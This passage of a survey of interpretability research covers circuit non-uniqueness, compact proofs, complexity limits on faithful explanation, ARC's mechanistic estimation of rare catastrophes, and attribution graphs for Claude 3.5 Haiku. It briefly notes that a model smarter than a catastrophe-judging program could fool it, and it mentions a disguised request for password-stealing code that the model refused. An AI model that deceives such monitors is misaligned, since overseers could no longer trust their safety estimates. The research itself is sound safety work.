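Several explanations can also pass the same tests on the same inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could try every possible circuit. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether exactly one of them is 1 ("exclusive or"). It has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output.

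They ran each part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND (1 if both inputs are 1) and OR (1 if at least one is). Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts outputs above 0.2 as "on" will call it an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will call it an AND gate, and both descriptions will fit every output.

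Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, including when they changed the neurons' values. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements altogether. As they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

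These results challenge Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a faithful explanation has a unique target, the network's own internal explanation. They adapt a well-known argument about science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. Similarly, they argue, an account that correctly predicts a network's values at every layer, and the effects of changing them, would be a strange coincidence if the network worked in some other way. But such coincidences were common in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

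A faithful explanation is still unique if it is a complete record of the network's calculation on a given input. Rival explanations appear when researchers simplify that record by leaving out neurons and rounding the remaining values to 0 or 1. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one explanation using sparsity, a measure of simplicity, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival.

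They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. This is reasonable for "exclusive or", because the competing explanations give the same outputs for all four possible pairs of inputs. In a large network, explanations that match on every tested prompt may still differ on an untested one.

### How an explanation becomes a proof

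Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a more demanding test, which is to use the explanation to prove something about the network. The statement to prove has the form "this network's accuracy is at least *b*", and the proof has two parts:

- a program that takes the network's weights and calculates *b*, together with a record of running it on the actual weights
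- a mathematical argument that the program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are

The record of the program's run is by far the longer part of a proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

One valid program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous. Another always returns zero, which is a true lower bound with a short proof, but is useless. An explanation makes a program between these two possible because it shows which calculations the program can skip. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program has to use whatever value would harm accuracy most.

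Gross and colleagues tried this on networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check them all. They trained 151 networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and later used 604 more to test the method on lists of various lengths. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much as 45.

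From this explanation they built 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simple lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

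**Checking only simple lists.** An attention head outputs a weighted average, so a network that gets certain simple lists right must also get mixtures of them right. For the list 40, 12, 7, 25, the program only has to check lists with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25. The bound falls below the true accuracy because the program assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and counts a list as wrong if the network fails on any of the simple lists checked for it.

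The head gives almost no weight to numbers far below the largest, so the program treats them all alike. It assumes that the most harmful one is present rather than checking each of them.

**Regrouping.** Suppose two parts of the network depend on the same input number. For one value of that number they contribute 0 and 10 to the right answer's score, and for another they contribute 10 and 0. The total is always 10. A program that looks for the worst case of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, which can never happen. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimate by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. The proof stays about the same length and establishes twice the accuracy.

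All of these bounds are true and cover every input. A shorter proof gives a less precise bound, since "at least 70.2%" rules out much less than "at least 95.3%". A bound of 95.3% allows for almost 800,000 wrong answers, while a typical network makes about 13,000.

Gross and colleagues found this conflict between length and tightness across their strategies. This is good evidence about the proofs they wrote but weaker evidence about all possible proofs, because the regrouping trick shows that a new idea can improve a bound while adding almost no length. Length is also only a rough proxy for simplicity. No reader can hold 2 million operations in mind, but the explanation itself, that the head attends to large numbers and copies them, fits in a sentence. The number of operations measures how much checking remains after the proof has used that explanation.

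### Faithful explanations and tighter bounds

Proofs of the same length can give different bounds for different networks, and faithfulness helps explain why. Some of the shorter proofs simplify a table of 64 by 64 attention scores to a single list of 64, as if the attention a number receives depended only on its own size and not on the last number in the input. This is nearly true for all the networks, but closer to true for some than for others. Gross and colleagues measured how much the single list dominated the rest of the table, and found that the bound was tighter when the list dominated more, even though the program performed the same number of operations.

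This is because the program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the simplified table. If the omitted remainder could change the lead by at most 3, the program can count the answer as correct. If it could change the lead by 6, the program can't, even if the network gets the answer right. A false account of the steps would leave a large remainder and a poor bound, so the proof tests the mechanism as well as the outputs. Other things affect the bound too, since the measure of faithfulness accounted for about 41% of the variation between networks in the strategy with the clearest trend.

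Small remainders can also add up. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each move a score up or down by 1. If they vary independently, the total will typically be about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they separately simplified each matrix used to produce the attention table. Each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

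One remedy they mention is to estimate the typical case instead of proving the worst case. That would suit an engineer who wants to know how a network usually performs, but it is less suitable for a safety case about malicious users, who deliberately search for the worst case.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Compact proofs can be used to compare rival explanations. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied them to networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group, the task on which the two teams mentioned earlier reached contradictory explanations. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

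The main practical obstacle is that someone has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to generate one from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that represents the activity of many layers as a combination of a few features. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of K, the error after that layer is at most Kε plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound grows to about 102 after ten layers. So far, the bounds are informative for some single layers but not for a whole model.

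In the same work, the researchers trained crosscoders for a small story-writing model so that a single feature would account for most of the input to each neuron, which makes the description simpler. They raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 60% with essentially no loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, simplicity and accuracy conflicted, and the error was a quarter higher at a share of 92%. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) likewise retrained a stand-in for part of GPT-2 and made it both sparser and provably closer to the original. The tools that researchers start with may therefore be well short of the best achievable combination of simplicity and accuracy.

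Others are seeking guarantees for circuits, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which concerns automated circuit discovery.

### Explanatory virtues and the complete record

A circuit, a simplified model and a proof can each do well by one standard and badly by another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore collected the qualities that philosophers of science value in explanations and used them to assess interpretability methods. The "straightforward explanation", the complete record of a network's calculation, lacks simplicity and other qualities on their list.

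| Virtue | Meaning | Does the complete record have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and descriptiveness | Fits the data as a whole, and each observation separately | Yes |
| Precision and power | Makes definite predictions, overall and for single observations | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Could turn out to be wrong | Yes |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Co-explanation and unification | Connects observations with one another | No |
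| Simplicity | Has few parts or a short description | No |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that nobody used in making it | No |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse if someone alters a detail | No |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | No |

The list also includes prior plausibility, meaning how likely the explanation is given what people already know.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. An explanation does well on it by connecting the observations, so that they are more probable together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and someone suggests that it has the same face on both sides, without saying which. Each toss taken separately then has a probability of 1/2, the same as for a fair coin. But the ten heads together also have a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin.

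Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary guards against patching it with extra clauses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. A clause that takes 20 bits to write must make the data at least a million times more probable to improve the score. The complete record of the network fails because slightly changing a single weight usually makes no difference to how well the network performs.

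They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They think research on circuits does poorly at unification, because it usually treats each circuit separately and ignores parts that several tasks share. They rate compact proofs highly because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. But they accept that the two conflict, and that the best available explanations can improve on one only by giving up some of the other.

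Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard the virtues as signs of truth, so they think a simpler explanation is more likely to be correct, other things being equal. If so, simplicity is evidence of accuracy as well as a help to the reader. The bracket experiments are a reason for caution, because the simpler account fitted the familiar data almost perfectly but was wrong about the network on new patterns.

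The complete record is faithful but too complex to follow, and corresponds to Levins's one-to-one model. A computer can easily produce it for a single input, but extending it to every input gives the longest of the proofs above, and computing power becomes a limit again. That proof took about 140 trillion operations for a one-layer network that takes four numbers as input. With ten numbers, there would be 64¹⁰ inputs to run, more than a billion billion.

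## 2025 and 2026: theorems on how short a faithful explanation can be

Gross and colleagues found a trick that doubled the accuracy they could prove without making the proof much longer. Someone might find a similar trick for any other explanation, and only a theorem about all possible explanations could rule that out. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) offer theorems of this kind. Both compare the length of an explanation with the length of the shortest computer program that could do the same job.

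### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it. Suzuki and Wang give the example of "01" written out a million times. The text has two million characters, but one line of code prints it, so its complexity is low. If someone tossed a coin two million times and wrote the results as 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list could print it.

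A function, such as the one a network computes, has a Kolmogorov complexity too. If a network outputs the absolute value of its input, its function has very low complexity even if the network has a million weights, because "drop the minus sign" takes only a few characters of code. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs between languages. The main drawback is that no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

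### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. The central theorem is that an explanation must differ from the model on at least one input if its program is shorter than the model's shortest program. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would compute the same function as the model while being shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is a contradiction.

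The theorem is almost true by definition, and it resembles Rudin's argument against stand-ins. It doesn't show that any particular network lacks a short and perfect explanation. Discovering the one-clause rule C for the invented network with 1,000 kinds of prompt would only show that the network's complexity had always been low.

Such discoveries would be rare among all possible functions, because only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs have at most *k* bits. Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" to each of 1,000 prompts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions from these prompts to answers, and a plain list of any one function's answers takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs have at most 980 bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 of these functions has a program at least 20 bits shorter than its list.

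Rao extends the argument to approximate explanations, claiming that for a random yes-or-no function, nearly any explanation noticeably shorter than the list gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. This claim is too strong. A program could store 600 of the 1,000 answers and, for the other 400, always give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be almost 400 bits shorter than the list and wrong on at most 200 inputs, or 20%. The proof's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length. For example, for nearly all functions on 1,000 prompts, no 150-bit program gets even three quarters of the answers right.

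Trained networks are not random functions, however. They work because their data contain regularities, and an explanation can be shorter if it uses the same regularities.

### Inputs that never occur

An error on one input may not matter in practice, so Rao also considers the average error, which weights each input by how often it occurs. According to a lemma in the paper, the average error is also above zero for every explanation whose program is shorter than the model's. The lemma holds if every input has some chance of occurring, but can fail if some inputs never occur.

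Suppose a network reads strings of 20 binary digits and outputs 0 or 1. Every string that users enter starts with 0, and for these the network copies the second digit. For strings that start with 1, its outputs are as irregular as coin tosses. There are 524,288 such strings, so a program that reproduces the whole network almost certainly needs about half a million bits. The explanation "copy the second digit" might need a hundred bits, and its average error on the strings users enter is zero.

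In the proof, Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on the inputs that occur. Rao argues that adding corrections for the other inputs would then give an impossibly short description of the original. But in this example the corrections themselves take about half a million bits, so the rebuilt description is no shorter than the original and there is no contradiction.

For this network, simplicity and faithfulness conflict only if the explanation must also cover strings that nobody enters. "Copy the second digit" is perfectly faithful on the inputs in use but wrong about a quarter of the time across all 20-digit strings. The wider range matters if, for example, a malicious user can enter a string that starts with 1, because the explanation is useless for predicting the network's output on such strings.

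Even when the lemma holds, it shows only that the average error is above zero. If one string in a billion starts with 1, the average error is only about one in two billion.

### Smooth functions and local explanations

Rao also studies smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. To make this exact, the paper requires that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

for some fixed number L. Suppose there are *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1. An explanation can divide the space of inputs into a grid with *m* cells along each side, and give one output for each cell. If it uses the output at the cell's centre, the error is at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1, the grid needs this many cells:

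| Number of inputs | Cells for an error of at most 0.1 | Cells for an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 64 | 225 |
| 10 | About 1.1 trillion | About 1.1 quadrillion |

The number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid always works, but some functions have shorter explanations. For example, the average of ten inputs is a smooth function that can be explained in one line.

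The paper therefore adds a lower bound, claiming that every short explanation of any smooth function has at least a certain error. A function that outputs 0.5 for every input is a counterexample, because it is smooth and a very short program describes it perfectly. The weaker claim that some smooth functions need very long explanations is true. For example, a smooth function of ten inputs can have either a bump of height 0.1 or a dip of depth 0.1 in each of 5¹⁰ cells of its input space, which gives 2^(5¹⁰) possible functions. No explanation with an error below 0.1 fits two of them, so at least one needs almost 10 million bits.

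Restricting scope to the inputs that occur in real data can also allow a simpler explanation. If a model takes 1,000 measurements that vary together, so that they always lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in Rao's bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

Restricting an explanation to the neighbourhood of a single input can shorten it even more. If L = 1 and the output at some input is 0.62, "the output is about 0.62" is right to within 0.1 for every input up to 0.1 away. Rao claims that for a neighbourhood of radius *r* and a permitted error of δ, the length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. The proof divides a large neighbourhood into small regions and assumes that a short program can return the right output for each without storing them all. But the program would still have to compute the outputs it doesn't store, so the argument is sound only for small neighbourhoods.

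A local explanation of this kind is faithful and simple, but gives no reason for the output. Covering every input would require a separate explanation for each cell of the grid, or about a trillion for ten inputs. The combined explanation would not be simple, even though each part would be.

### Rao's claim about regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error at the same time. If capabilities are unrestricted, developers may build models whose shortest program is longer than any a person could understand. Every understandable explanation of such a model must then be wrong about at least one input.

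That much follows, but the proof also requires the error to become more than negligible as models get more complex, which it doesn't show. The only guaranteed error is the smallest possible change to one output, which doesn't grow with the model's complexity, so an explanation that is wrong about one input in a trillion satisfies the theorem.

A regulation that limits both the length and the error of explanations may be impossible to satisfy for some models, and a demand for "full explainability" allows no error. Rao recommends that regulators state how much error they accept, with stricter limits for riskier uses. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may be contradictory, because it asks for "sufficient transparency" from high-risk systems that must remain accurate. But the theorem rules out only complete faithfulness, and transparency can be sufficient without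 being complete.

### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

In May 2026, Suzuki and Wang brought the AI system's performance into the argument. They proved that these four conditions cannot all hold:

- The system works in a complex environment, where even someone who has the input needs a lot of information to specify the right output.
- It performs well.
- Its explanation is interpretable.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

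They measure performance by the probability Q(y|x) that the system gives to the right output *y* for the input *x*. The system's "surprise" at the right output is −log Q(y|x), measured here in bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives a surprise of 3 bits. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*, and its average measures the complexity of the environment.

An explanation *e* is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's probability for every output, as precisely as anyone likes. Interpretability is harder to define, so Suzuki and Wang rely only on the fact that an interpretable explanation has to be short. Their inequality is:

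−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is now the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. In words, the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the length of the shortest program for the answer, apart from a small logarithmic term and a constant.

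The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the system's probabilities and use them to encode the answer *y*, giving shorter codes to more likely answers. A standard method does this in about −log Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation, the code and a fixed decoder make up a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest program that does so.

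### How long the explanation has to be

Suppose a prompt asks for a poem, and the shortest program that produces the poem from the prompt is 5,000 bits long. The system has memorised the poem and gives it a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs at least about 4,975 bits, or 711 characters. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 238 words a minute at 4.6 characters a word, reading it takes about 40 seconds.

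For a single prompt, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can contain the answer in full, so C(y|x) is at most the answer's length plus a constant. The constant c in the inequality is negative in the proof, which lowers the requirement further. Anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of about that length, so the inequality doesn't show that a completely faithful explanation of one response is too long to read.

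It becomes much more demanding when many prompts are treated as one long input. Suppose a million prompts each ask for a different poem of this kind, and the poems share nothing that would help compress them. The shortest program for all the answers is about 5 billion bits long, while the system's total surprise is only 1 million bits. A single explanation of how it answers all these prompts therefore needs almost 5 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits, so this explanation would take about 15 months to read. It would also be far too long to memorise, since the record for memorising digits of π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

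In this example, a completely faithful explanation is feasible for any one prompt but not for all of them together. The explanation's length comes from how much the system has memorised, and difficult reasoning need not add to it. A short program can multiply any two 50-digit numbers, so an explanation of how a system does a million such multiplications could also be short.

The inequality also sets no constraint if the surprise is as large as the complexity, as it may be when a prompt has countless equally good answers. Suzuki and Wang show that surprise and complexity can differ by any amount, but their example is a single fixed answer that no short program can produce. They can't calculate the complexity of a real environment, and they admit that a short program with excellent performance would remove the conflict. They doubt that one exists because computers wrote poorly until large language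 models arrived. This history is only suggestive, but the conclusion is plausible for any system that has learned millions of unrelated names, dates and quotations.

### Small errors and narrower questions

Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. The theorem as stated covers only perfect explanations, and they leave imperfect ones to future work.

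But the inequality applies indirectly to imperfect explanations, because every explanation is completely faithful to its own predictions. A short explanation's predictions must be poor for most of the million poems, so allowing a small error in each poem's probability would shorten the explanation very little.

Asking a narrower question shortens the explanation far more. If a reviewer wants to know only whether the system refuses each of the million prompts, a list of "yes" and "no" answers takes a million bits, or about 143,000 characters, which is a little over two hours' reading. Covering fewer aspects of behaviour, which is one way to reduce scope, makes the explanation 5,000 times shorter while keeping it right about every refusal. If a one-sentence rule correctly predicts whether the system refuses for all but 1,000 of the prompts, which neither theorem rules out, the reviewer can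 accept a known error of 0.1% or add a list of exceptions at about 20 bits each.

### What program length leaves out

Both theorems are mainly about behaviour. Two networks that compute absolute values have the same Kolmogorov complexity even if they do it by different steps. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem also covers a network's internal values if those values count as part of its output. An explanation that gets both the steps and the outputs right can't be shorter than the shortest one that only has to get the outputs right, but the theorems don't show how much longer it has to be.

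Program length is also only a rough guide to what people find difficult to understand. A program that plays perfect chess can be short, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. No computer could finish the search, and reading the program wouldn't help anyone see why a move is good. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure ignores running time.

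A text can also be easy to use without having a short equivalent. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, but anyone can look up a number in it. Suzuki and Wang answer a related objection by arguing that if a long text is easy because it is regular, it must have a short equivalent. But a directory is irregular, and people can use it because they need only one line at a time. A very long explanation with a good index could be simple enough for the same reason.

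### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for ways to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour in AI systems, questions whether a person needs to read the explanation at all. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations, written in a formal language, that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read the explanation and estimate some property of the network's outputs. The theorems don't rule this out, because the explanation doesn't have to be much shorter than the network.

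The center cares most about how often a model would cause a catastrophe. Estimating this by running the model on many random inputs and counting catastrophes fails if they are rare. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all true, and each has a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

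The center's main conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that an algorithm with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling. In the time it takes to run the network *s* times, the algorithm's squared error should be no more than the variance of the network's outputs divided by *s*, which is the squared error expected from *s* random samples. The explanation can be no larger than a fixed multiple of the network's size. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer, the center requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

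The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. Suppose a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep its estimate of 0 for every other input until it found a reason for the 1s, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs it would estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ. The estimate must therefore rest on a faithful explanation of the network, although no person has to understand that explanation.

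### Results for untrained networks

The center's main result so far is for networks with random weights, which is how networks start before training. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates average outputs from the weights without running the network on any input. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.)

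To illustrate the first step, suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and weights of 1.2 and 1.6. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. In later layers, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves and the neurons' outputs are related, so the method also tracks correlations within pairs and larger groups of neurons.

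The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, for a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With roughly the arithmetic of a million runs, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, whereas a million samples would probably contain no such event.

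These savings are in arithmetic operations, but the programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that the methods also break down as networks get deeper, and it launched the contest to find better ones. One entrant, skye_nygaard, reports in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) a score 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline. That entry used the same well-chosen inputs for every network, so beating random sampling doesn't always require an explanation of the network.

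Doing this is harder for trained networks, where training can make complicated correlations important. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, calls this goal "remarkably hard". The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even networks with a few hundred weights are still difficult to understand fully in the center's sense. The center hopes to build each explanation during training, updating it every time the weights change, with about as much computation as the training itself. The most ambitious version of its conjecture is that a mechanistic method, given a record of how training produced the weights, can match any way of estimating a network's behaviour. Such a method could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

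If the method worked for trained networks, a safety case could include a claim such as "fewer than one in a billion of these prompts leads to a catastrophe". The claim would be simple and precise, with a clear scope. A reviewer wouldn't have to follow the explanation behind it, but would have to trust the estimating algorithm, the choice of prompts and the program that decides what counts as a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center admits that a model smarter than this program could fool it.

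The estimate would also be weaker than a compact proof, which guarantees its bound. The algorithm doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. Instead, the center relies on showing that its method is accurate on average over training runs. A reviewer who has to approve one particular network might want more than average accuracy.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He put the chance of achieving the center's most ambitious goals at about 10%, and said that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports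 that in November 2026 he put the odds of a game-changing success at 5% or 10%.

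## 2025 and 2026: explaining large language models piece by piece

Since even a network with a few hundred weights is hard to explain completely, researchers who study large language models mostly look for partial explanations. They work with the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as it processes text. A single neuron's activation is rarely informative, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have tried four main ways around this problem, and each gives up something different.

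### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary describes a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a fixed pattern of activity that ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Researchers find the features by training a second, simpler network to convert activations into features and back, rewarding it for accurate reconstruction and for using few features at a time.

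Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of the model's neurons from their input. Its training minimises this quantity, summed over the layers:

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

Here y is the neurons' true output, ŷ is the prediction, aᵢ is how active feature i is, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the size of its effect. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features, and c controls how quickly it levels off. The number λ sets how much the error can increase in exchange for using one fewer feature. A higher λ makes the description simpler and less faithful.

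Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their largest dictionaries gave these results:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

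As the dictionaries for the 18-layer model grew, the error fell while the number of features active for each token (a word or part of a word) stayed about the same. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, both fell. Larger dictionaries therefore gave more faithful descriptions that were as short or shorter. These descriptions were simpler only in the number of features needed for each token, however, because the total number of features that someone might have to interpret grew from 300,000 to as many as 30 million.

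The part the features leave out can matter a great deal. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's neurons with the dictionary's predictions in every layer, small errors accumulated across layers. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

The dictionary also tends to miss more on unusual text. In one case, someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program to steal passwords and disguised the request with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the activity on the disguised words fell into the unexplained remainder, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. This is a serious weakness for a safety case, because people who attack a model often use unusual text.

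Larger dictionaries can also split a general concept into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. The description as a whole became more faithful, but each part had less scope.

Other researchers have made dictionaries easier to read by giving up detail. If 100 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 50,000 feature readings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on the average activity over a whole turn of conversation, which would reduce the readings to about 100. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when asked to use features to pick the right turn from ten, it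 succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the token-by-token ones.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues designed attribution graphs to show these steps for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations and where its attention heads attend.
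2. Replace the neurons with dictionary features, and add a correction wherever the features get the activations wrong.
3. Hold the attention fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

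The corrections make the graph's output match the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much the graph relies on the corrections. "Completeness" is the share of the input to important parts of the graph that comes from features or the prompt rather than from corrections. The "replacement score" is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through a correction.

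For one sample prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a chain. If features account for 80% of each link, they account for only 0.8³, or about 51%, of a three-link chain. A graph of the same prompt built with an older kind of dictionary, which treats each layer separately, scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement.

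The newer dictionaries help partly by shortening the chains, but this can introduce a different error. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the older dictionaries produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the newer ones merged them into features in the first layer. The older graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, which the newer graph leaves out. If the model works that way, the newer graph is simpler but less explanatorily faithful.

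Removing the less influential features makes the graph less complete. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, which asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 28 extra nodes raise completeness by 0.12, but the last 99 raise it by only 0.04. Returns also diminished for the invented network with 1,000 kinds of prompt.

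In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might first have identified the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

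Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, which the original answer alone could not establish.

However, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

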